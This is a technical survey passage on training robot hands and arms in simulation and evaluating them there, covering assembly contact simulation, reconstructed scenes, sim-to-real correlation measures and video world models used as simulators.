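Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn block-turning without randomization and about 100 years with full randomization, which took 1.5 hours and 50 hours respectively on their computers. The Rubik's Cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Training from scratch also slowed as the fixed randomization ranges widened, and Akkaya and colleagues suspect that sufficiently wide ranges would make learning impossible.

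Wide ranges can also make a policy cautious. The grip force a block needs is proportional to its mass divided by its friction, so the heaviest and most slippery block in the 2018 ranges needs $1.5/0.7$, or about 2.1, times the grip of a standard one. A policy that cannot tell the blocks apart has to squeeze every block that hard or drop some of them. A policy with memory can loosen its grip after sensing how the block moves, but it still has to avoid dropping the block in the first few seconds.

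Better hardware has made the required computation easier to run. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which trains robot hands from human demonstrations, runs 16,384 simulated environments at once on a single graphics processor and randomises the hand's friction between 0.2 and 1.0. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still uses automatic widening of the randomisation ranges to train a simulated hand to turn a large cube, with two billion frames of training per policy.

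### Simulating screw threads and tight holes

Precise simulation is a more practical goal in assembly, because manufacturers usually have exact digital models of their parts. Most of the difficulty is also in representing the parts' shape. If the physics engine replaces a nut with its convex hull, the hole is filled in and the nut cannot turn on a bolt.

In *Factory*, Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) built a contact method for NVIDIA's PhysX engine that keeps the parts' detailed shapes. For each part, the engine stores a signed distance field, a three-dimensional grid of numbers $\phi(x)$ that give the distance from each point $x$ to the part's surface and are negative inside the part. If a point $x$ on the bolt lies inside the nut, $-\phi(x)$ in the nut's field is the depth of the overlap, and the gradient $\nabla\phi(x)$ points along the shortest way out. The engine can look up both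 almost instantly, without comparing thousands of triangles.

This method finds about 16,000 contacts between one small nut and its bolt, far too many to solve in thousands of parallel simulations. The engine therefore groups contacts that push in similar directions and keeps about 300, favouring deep overlaps and groups that cover a large area. The motion can stay accurate because a rigid body responds only to the total force and torque, and a few well-placed contacts can supply the same totals. With this reduction, one graphics processor simulated 1,024 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time. The fastest general-purpose simulator that Narang and colleagues found in earlier work simulated one pair at one-twentieth of real-time speed.

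Factory made the shapes more precise but still solved the contacts approximately, using Gauss-Seidel iterations. Narang and colleagues tested the Factory policies only in simulation.

### Discarding attempts that cheat

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used Factory's contact method to train policies that transferred to a real Franka arm, which inserted pegs and gears with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The fast simulation still let parts overlap slightly, so a policy could earn reward by pushing a peg through the wall of its hole.

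The researchers measured the deepest overlap $d$ in each attempt. They ignored the attempt during learning if $d$ exceeded 1 mm and otherwise multiplied its total reward by

$$1-\tanh(d/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the weight falls. An attempt with no overlap keeps its full reward, and deeper overlaps earn less. In simulated tests, policies trained with both rules succeeded in about 85% to 88% of attempts. Policies trained with only one rule, or neither, stayed below 40%. The penalty therefore helped the policy learn the task at all, in addition to discouraging it from exploiting the error.

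Tang and colleagues did not randomize the dynamics, partly because they thought it "may penalize precision". They removed the artificial friction and damping that developers often add to keep a simulation stable, which reduced the arm's tendency to stop short of its target. They used the controller to correct much of the remaining error. Normally each action sets the target relative to the arm's current position, so joint friction can hold the arm a few millimetres away indefinitely. Their controller sets each new target relative to the previous one, so if the arm does not move, the commands add up until the motors overcome the friction. The average position error on the real arm was about 2 mm, even without a precise friction model.

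On the real robot, the policies inserted the part completely in 100 of 120 trials and partly in another 10. These trials included two kinds of electrical plug that the policies had not trained on, and the peg policy inserted them completely in 17 of 20 attempts. The robot succeeded in 107 of 120 trials when it also had to find, pick up and carry the part. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, both of which depend on friction.

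*AutoMate* (2024) extended the method to 100 different two-part assemblies. In many of the digital models, the parts overlapped even when correctly assembled, so the researchers first moved their surfaces apart. They generated examples of assembly by having a simulated robot take the parts apart and reversing its path. In 200 real trials over 20 assemblies, with clearances of 0.5 to 1.0 mm, policies trained for a single assembly succeeded 86.5% of the time. One policy trained for all 20 succeeded 84.5% of the time. These rates were about as high as in simulation, but the parts were 3D-printed and fit more loosely than many industrial ones.

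### Limiting force and randomizing what remains

A policy that knows only positions can press too hard and knock a part out of the gripper. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, let the policy read the contact force, which the Franka arm estimates from torque sensors in its joints. During training they subtracted a penalty whenever the force $F$ exceeded a limit $F_{\text{limit}}$:

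$$R_{\text{force}}=-\beta\max\left(0,\;\|F\|-F_{\text{limit}}\right)$$

The limit is also an input to the policy, so an engineer can change it without retraining. Noseworthy and colleagues kept Factory's precise shapes but randomised friction, part mass, controller strength and the force lost in the robot's joints.

The table gives real-world success rates when the estimated position of the fixed part is off by up to 5 mm. Each figure covers 45 trials and has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

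| Task | FORGE | Without force readings | Without randomized dynamics | IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an 8 mm peg | 84% | 82% | 91% | 82% |
| Mesh a gear | 98% | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Start a 16 mm nut on a bolt | 69% | 40% | 56% | 36% |

Force readings made the clearest difference, but only for the nut, which slipped in the gripper more easily than the other parts. Randomizing the dynamics did not reliably change success in these trials. In another test, where the researchers altered the controller's strength, policies trained without randomization performed less consistently. Randomization may also have made the policies slightly more cautious with the peg, which took 2.8 seconds to insert instead of 2.0, but the gear and the nut showed no clear slowdown.

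The adjustable force limit was tested on a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons to close. The robot started with a limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 newtons whenever the policy did not report success. It closed the buckle in all ten trials but failed to recognise its success in two. The robot also assembled a complete planetary gearbox in three of five attempts, and both failures occurred at the large gear.

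Rates this high may not carry over to another laboratory. Even with detailed contact geometry, a nearly perfect score in simulation is a poor predictor of real success. *CoRMA* (2026) tested FORGE policies that were nearly perfect in simulation and found real success rates of 25.0% for the gear and 12.5% for the peg. CoRMA counted an insertion only if a probing movement afterwards confirmed it, which may explain part of the difference. Its own method, which infers the type of contact during the task, threaded a nut in 16 of 27 trials, while FORGE succeeded in none of 20.

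*InsertAnything* (2026) trained policies with force feedback using only simulated data. On real robots, they inserted parts with clearances as small as 0.02 mm, a twenty-fifth of the clearance in the FORGE peg task. A policy trained only on a hexagonal part succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight other real tasks. The simulator probably did not predict every contact force with comparable precision. A policy that detects when the part is pressing against an edge can move it sideways and try again, so it may need the direction of the force more than its exact size.

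### Simulated touch

The force readings in FORGE came from the arm, so they gave only the total force on the gripper. A tactile sensor in a fingertip can show where an object is touching, how hard it is pressing and whether it has begun to slip, but only indirectly. The Shadow hand's sensors, for example, measure the pressure of a fluid inside the fingertip. Andrychowicz and colleagues left these sensors out because the reading also depends on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which they could not simulate convincingly.

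Calculating how a soft fingertip deforms with the finite element method is usually too slow for reinforcement learning. A cheaper approximation applies the spring contact described earlier at each sensing point on a rigid fingertip. With a signed distance field for the object, the pressure at a sensing point $x$ is

$$p(x)=k\max\left(0,-\phi(x)\right),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the pad. If $k$ is 20 kilopascals per millimetre, an overlap of half a millimetre gives 10 kilopascals, or 1 newton over a square centimetre. A second spring can represent sideways stretching, up to the limit set by friction. This approximation treats each point separately, whereas real rubber pressed in one place also moves and bulges nearby.

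A simulated reading is useful only if the real sensor and motors respond in a similar way. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) combines fast tactile simulation with a measured relationship between motor current and torque, and randomizes the remaining motor errors. Policies trained this way controlled force on a real five-fingered hand without further training. According to the paper, simulation has spread more slowly in manipulation than in walking because tactile sensors and motor models are limited.

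The FORGE comparison is the clearest test of what contact sensing adds on a real robot, although it measured force at the wrist instead of touch at the fingertips. Force readings raised success with the nut from 40% to 69% and helped the policy recognise when it had finished. When the policy stopped early because it predicted success, it was right 74% of the time with force readings and 33% without them. A threaded nut and a loose one differ in height by a fraction of a millimetre, so even a perfectly rendered camera image would barely help a policy tell them apart. Tang and colleagues expect simulated touch to reduce slipping and wedging too, but they had not tested it.

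### What hands can now do without real training data

In 2026, robot hands can use tools and assemble parts after training only in simulation. *SimToolReal* (2026) trained one policy for many tools and reports strong results over 120 real attempts at 24 tasks. The policy receives the tool's estimated position and a rough box around the part to grasp, not an image. A vision system trained on other data processes the images, so the policy's training avoids most of the visual gap between simulation and reality.

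*Play2Perfect* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for assembly. Its hand inserted a part in 10 of 10 trials with 10 mm of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. It inserted a screw-in leg in 7 of 10 trials and tightened it in 5 of those 7. Of 18 failures across all tasks, 8 were drops, 6 were timeouts and 4 were severe object-tracking errors. Most failures happened during the final contact, when the fingers can also hide the part from the camera, so it is hard to tell whether poor physics or poor vision caused them.

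*DexSim2Real* (2026) gives more credit to images. It adjusts its randomization using feedback on how realistic the simulated scenes look, and it combines several kinds of sensor. The paper attributes its gains to both. For turning an object in the hand, its success rate was 81.4% in simulation and 71.2% in reality, compared with 63.8% and 42.5% for automatic domain randomization and 65.3% and 32.1% for ordinary randomization. These comparisons change more than one thing, so they do not show how much of the gain came from better images.

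Other researchers still use real data to correct the simulated hand. According to *DexFormer* (2026), a method called DexNDM has the real hand collect its own data while interacting with objects and trains a network to predict each joint's movement. A second policy then learns to correct the actions of the policy trained in simulation. This extends the motor networks used for walking robots, and it may capture some of the load an object puts on each joint without a separate model of the object. With this method, the hand rotated a wide variety of objects without precise tracking of their positions. DexFormer itself trains one policy on many randomized hands, without a joint-prediction network, and the policy infers from recent motion which hand it is controlling.

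Zero-shot transfer can still involve measurements from the real robot. OpenAI fitted its simulated fingers to recordings, and *Closing the Reality Gap* measured how motor current relates to torque, but neither trained its policy on real attempts at the task. Training in simulation alone is now enough for turning a familiar block, using tools when tracking is good, and many rigid insertions by an arm. Hands are less reliable at tight insertions, and DexNDM still used real interaction data to rotate varied objects.

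## Robot scores in reconstructed scenes compared with reality

Manufacturers usually have exact digital models of parts such as pegs and gears, but such models rarely exist for home settings such as kitchens. Researchers therefore build simulated copies of real scenes from photographs or video. They use these copies to train policies and, increasingly, to test policies that learned from real demonstrations. These tests are useful only if policies that do well in simulation also do well on the real robot.

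### From a video to a scene that a robot can change

Gaussian splatting rebuilds a photographed scene as many small coloured blobs, each with a position, orientation, size, colour and opacity. Software first estimates where the camera was for each video frame. It then draws the blobs from those positions and adjusts them to reduce the difference between each drawn image $\hat I_i$ and the real frame $I_i$:

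$$L=\sum_i\|\hat I_i-I_i\|^2$$

The reconstructed scene can look like a photograph even from viewpoints the original camera didn't capture, so it suits robots with a wrist camera, whose view changes whenever the arm moves.

The formula compares only pixels, so the blobs reproduce the scene's appearance but not its mechanics. They have no mass, and a simulated finger would pass through the mug. A single collision surface around the whole scene would stop the finger but leave the mug fused to the table, so a robot could learn to drive around the scene but not to pick anything up.

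*POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PolaRiS, a system that turns video of a room and a robot into a simulation with collisions and a movable robot. The researchers film the room and the robot separately for a few minutes each. They keep a printed board of known dimensions in view because video from one moving camera does not reveal absolute size. PolaRiS represents what was filmed with flat discs instead of rounded blobs because discs follow real surfaces more closely. It computes depth images from the discs, merges them into a signed distance field and extracts a mesh, which Isaac Sim uses for collisions. The simulated camera images still come from the discs. The system attaches each of the robot's discs to one link of the arm so that the discs move with the arm.

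Each movable object needs its own shape. Jain and colleagues photograph each object and use a generative model to turn the pictures into a complete 3D shape. The model fills in surfaces that the camera did not see, so those parts of the collision shape are a guess. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-Playground*, start from a single photograph of the whole scene. Their software outlines the objects, removes them one at a time and paints in the background behind each. Another model then builds a shape for every object and estimates its size and position.

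Neither PolaRiS nor GS-Playground measures mass or friction. PolaRiS multiplies an object's volume by a default density unless the user enters a mass. GS-Playground uses values that the developer sets or randomizes. PolaRiS needs less than 20 minutes of human work per scene, partly because nobody has to measure how the objects behave.

Splatting also handles lighting poorly because it stores the room's light as part of each blob's colour. When the robot moves a mug, the mug's shadow does not move with it. Jia and colleagues also list transparent and highly reflective objects as difficult.

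A scan of a closed cabinet doesn't show where the door pivots or how hard it is to open. For *ArtVIP* (Jin, Che and colleagues, 2025), professional modellers built 992 jointed objects by hand, including drawers, ovens and refrigerators. They used convex hulls for simple parts and split complex ones into several shapes. Each joint follows a spring-and-damper formula like the one for the walking robots' legs, but its stiffness and target can change with its position, so a refrigerator door can swing freely when open and pull itself shut when nearly closed. To check a drawer, the researchers pulled the real one with hanging weights, using forces of 1 to 2.5 newtons, and recorded its motion with optical tracking. The simulated drawer moved almost the same distance once they had tuned its joint.

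### Correct rankings and correct scores

To test a simulator, researchers run several policies in simulation and in reality and compare the results. Let $R_i$ be the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated score, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns only the order of the policies. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in score. It then averages these differences over all $N$ policies:

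$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_i\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator reverses the pair and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

Both measures can be perfect even when every simulated score is wrong. If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials and in 40%, 30% and 20% of simulated ones, $r$ is 1 and MMRV is 0. A developer could rely on the simulation to choose the best policy, but would think it succeeds half as often as it does. Scores that are nearly right can also put the wrong policy first, as when the real rates are 60%, 58% and 20% and the simulated ones are 58%, 60% and 20%.

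A high correlation may also be weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. In one *ArtVIP* experiment, a robot arm learned to close a rubbish bin by reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers tested five checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training, with 100 simulated and 30 real trials each. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.9886. But a policy normally improves as it trains, so any quantity that rises during training will correlate with its real success. Suppose five successive checkpoints succeed in 20%, 30%, 60%, 85% and 95% of real trials. Simply numbering them from 1 to 5, without running a simulator, gives a correlation of 0.985 with those success rates.

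The researchers found a large sim-to-real gap when they used the same collection of objects for training. Across four real tasks and two types of policy, average success was about 20% after training on 100 simulated demonstrations and 51% after training on 100 real ones. Combining the two sets raised average success to 64%, so the simulated data were still useful.

Later studies took both measures from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks published in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER was the first to show that simulation could be used to evaluate manipulation policies built for real robots. It placed the simulated robot and objects in front of a photograph of the real background, which works only if the camera stays still. Most recent general-purpose policies also use a camera on the wrist, which moves with the arm. Splatting allows the camera to move.

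### Packing a toy, routing a rope and pushing a block

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) includes objects that most robot simulators handle badly. A robot arm had to pack a plush sloth into a small box, thread a cotton rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers trained two smaller networks, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and two pretrained vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$. Each learned from 39 to 60 real demonstrations per task and no simulated ones.

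The researchers modelled the toy and the rope from film of a person handling each. Each simulated object is a dense network of small masses joined by springs, with 3,095 masses for the toy. An optimiser adjusts the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moves like the filmed one. The coloured blobs move with the masses. The block is simulated with the same kind of network, but with very stiff springs.

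Zhang and colleagues also corrected the images' colours, because they had scanned the scene with a phone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. They compared five real images with rendered images from the same viewpoints and fitted a formula that converts one set of colours into the other.

Checkpoints of every policy were tested from the same 16 to 27 starting positions in the reconstructed scenes and in reality. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real scores for each task, with MMRV in brackets.

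| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | T-block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete version | 0.944 (0.076) | 0.901 (0.174) | 0.915 (0.108) |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 (0.200) | 0.714 (0.343) | 0.529 (0.354) |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 (0.241) | 0.832 (0.248) | 0.905 (0.100) |
| Isaac Lab | Not tested | 0.237 (0.270) | 0.649 (0.196) |

Isaac Lab could not simulate grasping the plush toy stably, and the researchers had to represent the rope as a chain of rigid links. That simplification probably explains much of Isaac Lab's low correlation for the rope. Its images were also less realistic, so the comparison does not separate the effects of physics from those of appearance.

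The two weakened versions of the simulator separate the effects of appearance and physics. Removing the colour correction worsened the match between simulated and real scores more for the rope and the block, while removing the fitted physics worsened it more for the toy. Changing the block's friction barely changed the correlation. Wei and colleagues had found that physics mattered more than images when a robot pushed a similar block, but their policies learned partly from simulated pushes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policies had learned from real ones and the simulator only had to rank them.

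The sizes of the two changes are also hard to compare, because in the version without fitted physics, the toy and the rope still had a single overall stiffness estimated from the same video. A worse starting value might have lowered the correlation much further.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the physics alone by replaying the commands from the robot's real trials, so the simulated images could not influence its actions. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 79% of toy trials, 87% of rope trials and 91% of block trials. For the toy, 37 replays succeeded where the real robot had failed, and 25 failed where it had succeeded. The researchers suspect that the simplified contact or friction made packing slightly too easy.

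Including checkpoints from early in training also raises these correlations, since a wide range of success rates makes a high correlation easier to reach. But some policies got worse with more training, which the number of training steps alone would not predict. The Diffusion Policy for packing the toy did best after 5,000 steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality.

### Testing general-purpose policies in new rooms

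Zhang and colleagues trained each policy on one task in one place. Jain and colleagues used PolaRiS to test five vision-language-action models in six scenes, with rigid objects such as blocks, cups and scissors. They ran each policy 20 times per scene in reality and 50 times in simulation, and gave partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting.

Without further training, the policies' simulated scores were too unreliable to rank them accurately. The researchers blamed small visual differences, such as missing shadows and artefacts from the splatting. They therefore trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other reconstructed scenes, which shared no objects with the test scenes. After this co-training, the average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83, and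 the lowest for any single scene was 0.81. Too much extra training reduced the agreement.

The simulated scores come from co-trained copies of the policies, which differ slightly from the originals used for the real scores. This is acceptable for choosing between models, provided co-training doesn't help some much more than others. One policy did transfer to the simulator noticeably worse than the rest. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark, but based on only four policies.

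Jain and colleagues then varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller's strength by up to 10%. Every policy scored lower, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. Moderate physical errors can therefore leave a ranking mostly intact while making the scores less accurate. The paper describes the original values both as Isaac Sim's defaults and as the result of system identification, so it is unclear how accurate they were.

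The choice of renderer also mattered. Replacing splatting with ray tracing, or removing the textures, weakened the correlation, although co-training kept it fairly high in every version. The researchers considered visual mismatch the main source of error, partly because of an experiment that combined real and simulated components. *PolaRiS* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, reports that one policy's performance did not fall when it saw real images but the real arm moved to the positions reached by the simulated arm. When the policy saw simulated images and the simulated arm copied the real one, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

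This is evidence that images matter, but it is weaker evidence about physics than it first appears. In the first case, only the arm's motion was simulated, and the robot still touched real objects. In the second, the objects were simulated, so contact errors could have contributed to the drop. The experiment shows that the simulated arm followed commands well enough, but not whether a simulated cup slides or tips like a real one.

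### Whether policies fail for the same reasons

A simulator can rank policies correctly but still give a wrong picture of what makes them fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models on a real robot and in three simulated benchmarks (REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER). The study covers nine table-top tasks, and in each the researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the wording of the instruction, the layout of the scene, or the object to be handled.

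For each policy, the least harmful type of change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table shows the average scores and how well each benchmark reproduced the real ranking of the policies. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order.

| Setting | Appearance | Wording | Layout | New object | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | |
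| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not available | 0.40 |

Unfamiliar objects hurt the real robot's performance most, and changes in appearance had almost no effect. REALM reproduced this order of effects. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main weakness and might have collected the wrong training data. SIMPLER greatly exaggerated the effect of appearance, and its low rank correlation is consistent with Jain and colleagues' view that SIMPLER works poorly for recent policies.

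The researchers attribute these differences to the realism of the simulators. To support this, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, and the ranking of the policies did not change. Mismatched objects are therefore less likely to explain the results. But the three benchmarks also use different physics engines, renderers and scenes, so the study can't show whether better images or better physics made REALM more reliable.

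The real rankings are uncertain too. Each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change, or about 45 across all nine tasks. A success rate based on 45 trials has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the order of closely matched policies could easily change if the trials were repeated.

As with PolaRiS, a little fine-tuning of the policies in REALM improved the simulator's predictions, raising the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement, but with twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and no longer responded normally to changes such as a reworded instruction.

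### Training policies in reconstructed scenes

Reinforcement learning in a reconstructed scene requires a fast simulator. Zhang and colleagues' soft-body simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames per second on one graphics processor. Jia and colleagues discard about 70% of the blobs in each static scene, and GS-Playground can draw about 10,000 images per second across 2,048 simulated scenes.

They used it to train an arm to grasp a block from colour images by reinforcement learning. The policy, trained without any real data, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on the real robot. Policies trained in Isaac Lab, ManiSkill3 and MuJoCo Playground with the same network and randomization each failed all 20 trials.

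The result favours visual realism, since the reconstructed scene closely resembled the real one and the others looked different. But GS-Playground also has its own physics engine, designed to avoid the slow creep of MuJoCo's soft contacts, so the simulators differed in physics as well as rendering. The randomization covered the camera's position and the brightness, contrast and exposure of the images. OpenAI's researchers had overcome a large visual difference between simulation and reality by also varying textures and materials, and the three lower-scoring simulators might have done better with such training.

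Better object models can also help. *ArtVIP* trained two types of policy to open a microwave, using simulated demonstrations with either its own models or those from PartNet-Mobility, an older collection. On an unfamiliar real microwave, the two types succeeded in 41% and 45% of trials when trained with the *ArtVIP* models, and in 32% and 35% when trained with the older ones. The collections differ in appearance and joint behaviour, so it is unclear which difference caused the improvement.

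In *EmbodieDreamer*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) corrected both physics and images. They ran a simulator with 50 random combinations of friction, stiffness and damping for the robot arm. They then trained a small network to predict the resulting motion and used its gradients to adjust the values to match real recordings. The fit took 22 minutes, compared with 3.6 hours for the random search used in SIMPLER, but its total error was only 3.7% lower. The error in the gripper's orientation fell, while the error in its position rose by 10%.

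A video-generation model turned plain simulated images into realistic footage. The researchers started with policies trained on 50 real demonstrations per task with a single camera view, then trained them further with reinforcement learning in the corrected simulator. The average success rate on the real robot, counting only completed tasks, rose from 42.5% to 77.5%. A policy with three camera views and no reinforcement learning averaged 60%.

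The researchers did not repeat the training with plain images or with the original physical settings, so the contribution of each correction is unknown. Their reward measured only how close the gripper finished to its target, so a policy could earn it even if the simulator modeled the contact between gripper and object incorrectly.

World Labs makes much broader claims for a proprietary system it gained by acquiring SceniX, where several members of Zhang's team had worked. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in reconstructed scenes and then run on several types of real robot. The robots reportedly performed five of the tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test tubes, for an hour each without human intervention. The company does not give success rates for these tasks or compare versions with better and worse physics.

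World Labs also tested its simulator's predictions on one task, in which two arms pass a cube between them. It ran each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, half of them with the cube in positions outside the range used in training. It reports that the policies ranked the same in simulation as in reality, and succeeded and failed in similar regions. Like Jain and colleagues, World Labs does not claim that the success rates match, and it argues that a simulator can be useful even if they don't.

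## Tests of video models used as simulators

Unlike the reconstructed scenes in the previous section, an action-conditioned world model doesn't need a physics engine to move objects. It is a neural network that takes a starting observation and a sequence of robot actions and predicts what the cameras will record, usually as video. The network learns from recordings of robots how scenes change, so developers don't have to build collision shapes or measure friction. They use these models to generate training data, compare possible actions before the robot takes one, and test policies without a robot.

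A video model replaces both the physics engine and the renderer, but outputs only images. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 200 papers on such models, 163 of which present a working system. Only 6 of the 163 systems let a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs. With the others, a tester has to judge the physics from the images, which can look convincing even when the outcome is wrong.

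### Training and running a world model

Developers usually start with a network trained on ordinary video and continue its training on robot recordings. *BWM* (2026), which presents a world model for robot arms, gives a typical recipe. Each training clip contains the first image of the scene, the 8 most recent frames, the next 72 frames and the robot's actions. An encoder compresses the future frames into an array of numbers $x$, and the training program mixes this with random noise $\epsilon$:

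$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)x+\sigma\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network $f_\theta$ receives the noisy future, the earlier images $h$ and the actions $a$. Leaving out a weighting factor, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(x_\sigma,h,a,\sigma)-(\epsilon-x)\big\|^2.$$

In flow matching, the target $\epsilon-x$ points from the clean video towards the noise. To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

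For a longer rollout, the last generated frames become the history for the next 72. Each prediction then builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. BWM adds a little noise to the history during training and use, which trains the network to handle imperfect frames. It also keeps the first real image as a fixed reference.

An open-loop rollout uses recorded actions, while in a closed-loop rollout a policy chooses each action from the generated images and the model predicts the images that follow. Many policies also need the robot's joint positions. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one network to predict joint positions along with the views from several cameras. Without predicted positions, a tester must assume that the arm carried out the last command exactly, which hides any lag or blocked movement.

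### Why a missed grasp can look like a success

Training rewards the model for reproducing its recordings, and most robot recordings are successful demonstrations. Suppose 980 of 1,000 recorded grasps lift a piece of fruit. A model that shows a lift whenever the gripper closes near the fruit is wrong only 20 times. To get those 20 right, it would have to detect a gap of a few millimetres that the gripper may be hiding. If a policy under test closes the gripper near the fruit but misses it in 400 of 1,000 grasps, the same model shows those 400 misses as lifts.

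The loss also gives small objects little weight. A fruit 40 pixels across covers about half a percent of a 640-by-480 image, so drawing it in the wrong place barely changes the loss averaged over the whole frame. In other cases, the starting image lacks the information needed to predict the motion, as with the two mugs that look alike but slide differently.

*BWM* measured how much a world model's predictions improve when its training data includes failures. One policy succeeded in 50.67% of real trials, averaged over six tasks with 25 trials each. A world model trained only on successes predicted 87.33%, and one trained on failures as well predicted 58.67%. For the task of pushing a ball into a box, the policy's real success rate was 32%, and the two models predicted 96% and 36%. Including failures raised the correlation between predicted and real success across the six tasks from about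 0.16 to 0.91.

Large errors remained on individual tasks. The model trained with failures predicted 88% success at folding a towel, when the real rate was 64%, and 24% at wiping a whiteboard, when the real rate was 36%. The correlation is also uncertain because the test covered only one policy and six tasks, but an error of 37 percentage points in the average success rate is too large to be due to chance.

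### Video scores and usefulness to a robot

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that produce better-looking video are more useful. It scored videos from 14 models on 16 measures, including sharpness, smoothness of motion and accuracy of the arm's path, and averaged these into a composite score. The composite correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness as training data and 0.360 with success at planning a robot's actions.

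To measure how useful the models' output was as training data, the researchers had each model generate 25 trajectories for each of two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. They trained the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ on these trajectories and counted its successes. To test planning, they had a world model generate a video of the task being done, and a second network converted the video into robot commands. Both tests ran in the RoboTwin simulator, so they measure success under that simulator's physics, not on a real robot.

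Shang and colleagues conclude that visual quality does not necessarily make a model useful for robots. Their correlations support this only weakly, because the training-data and planning tests covered only six of the 14 models. Leaving out Genie Envisioner, which has by far the lowest video score of the six, raises the correlation between video score and planning from 0.36 to 0.84 and lowers the correlation between video score and usefulness as training data from 0.60 to 0.32.

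The composite is also a poor measure of visual realism, since it includes the arm's path and the plausibility of contacts. Image quality, one of its purely visual parts, has a correlation of 0.83 with usefulness as training data across the same six models. With so few models, this correlation is also unreliable, but it does not suggest that image quality is irrelevant.

The commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 received the highest human ratings, including for physical plausibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, both scored only about 0.12 for matching the arm's real path, while Ctrl-World, a model built for robots, scored 0.48. The commercial models receive a written instruction instead of the robot's actions, so they lack the information needed to reproduce the exact path. Their high ratings still show that people can rate a video highly even when its robot moves differently from the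 real one.

*BWM* later reported the highest composite score on this benchmark. Policies trained on the model's videos succeeded in 98% and 91% of simulated trials on the two tasks, compared with 77% and 66% for policies trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations. Adding BWM to the other six models raises the correlation between the composite score and usefulness as training data to 0.86. BWM was the best source of training data even though its images were less sharp than those of Wan 2.6, its closest rival on the composite (0.48 against 0.68). It followed the arm's path far more accurately (0.64 against 0.12).

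### Accurate control and attractive images

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested world models as planning aids. At each step, an agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan whose video looks most promising. All four types of task took place in simulators.

The clearest result came from active recognition, in which an agent moves through a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. The agent succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a world model, and in 58.3% with the video generator Wan 2.1, controlled by text. Training the generator further on pairs of actions and images raised success to 62.6%. Across models, success rose with controllability, which the researchers measured by comparing each predicted image with what the agent saw after moving. Scores for image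 quality and visual appeal predicted success poorly.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The measure of controllability compares images, so it also penalises wrong colours and textures. The best result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text commands and had no extra training on actions. Active recognition involves moving a camera past objects without touching them, so it provides little evidence about contact.

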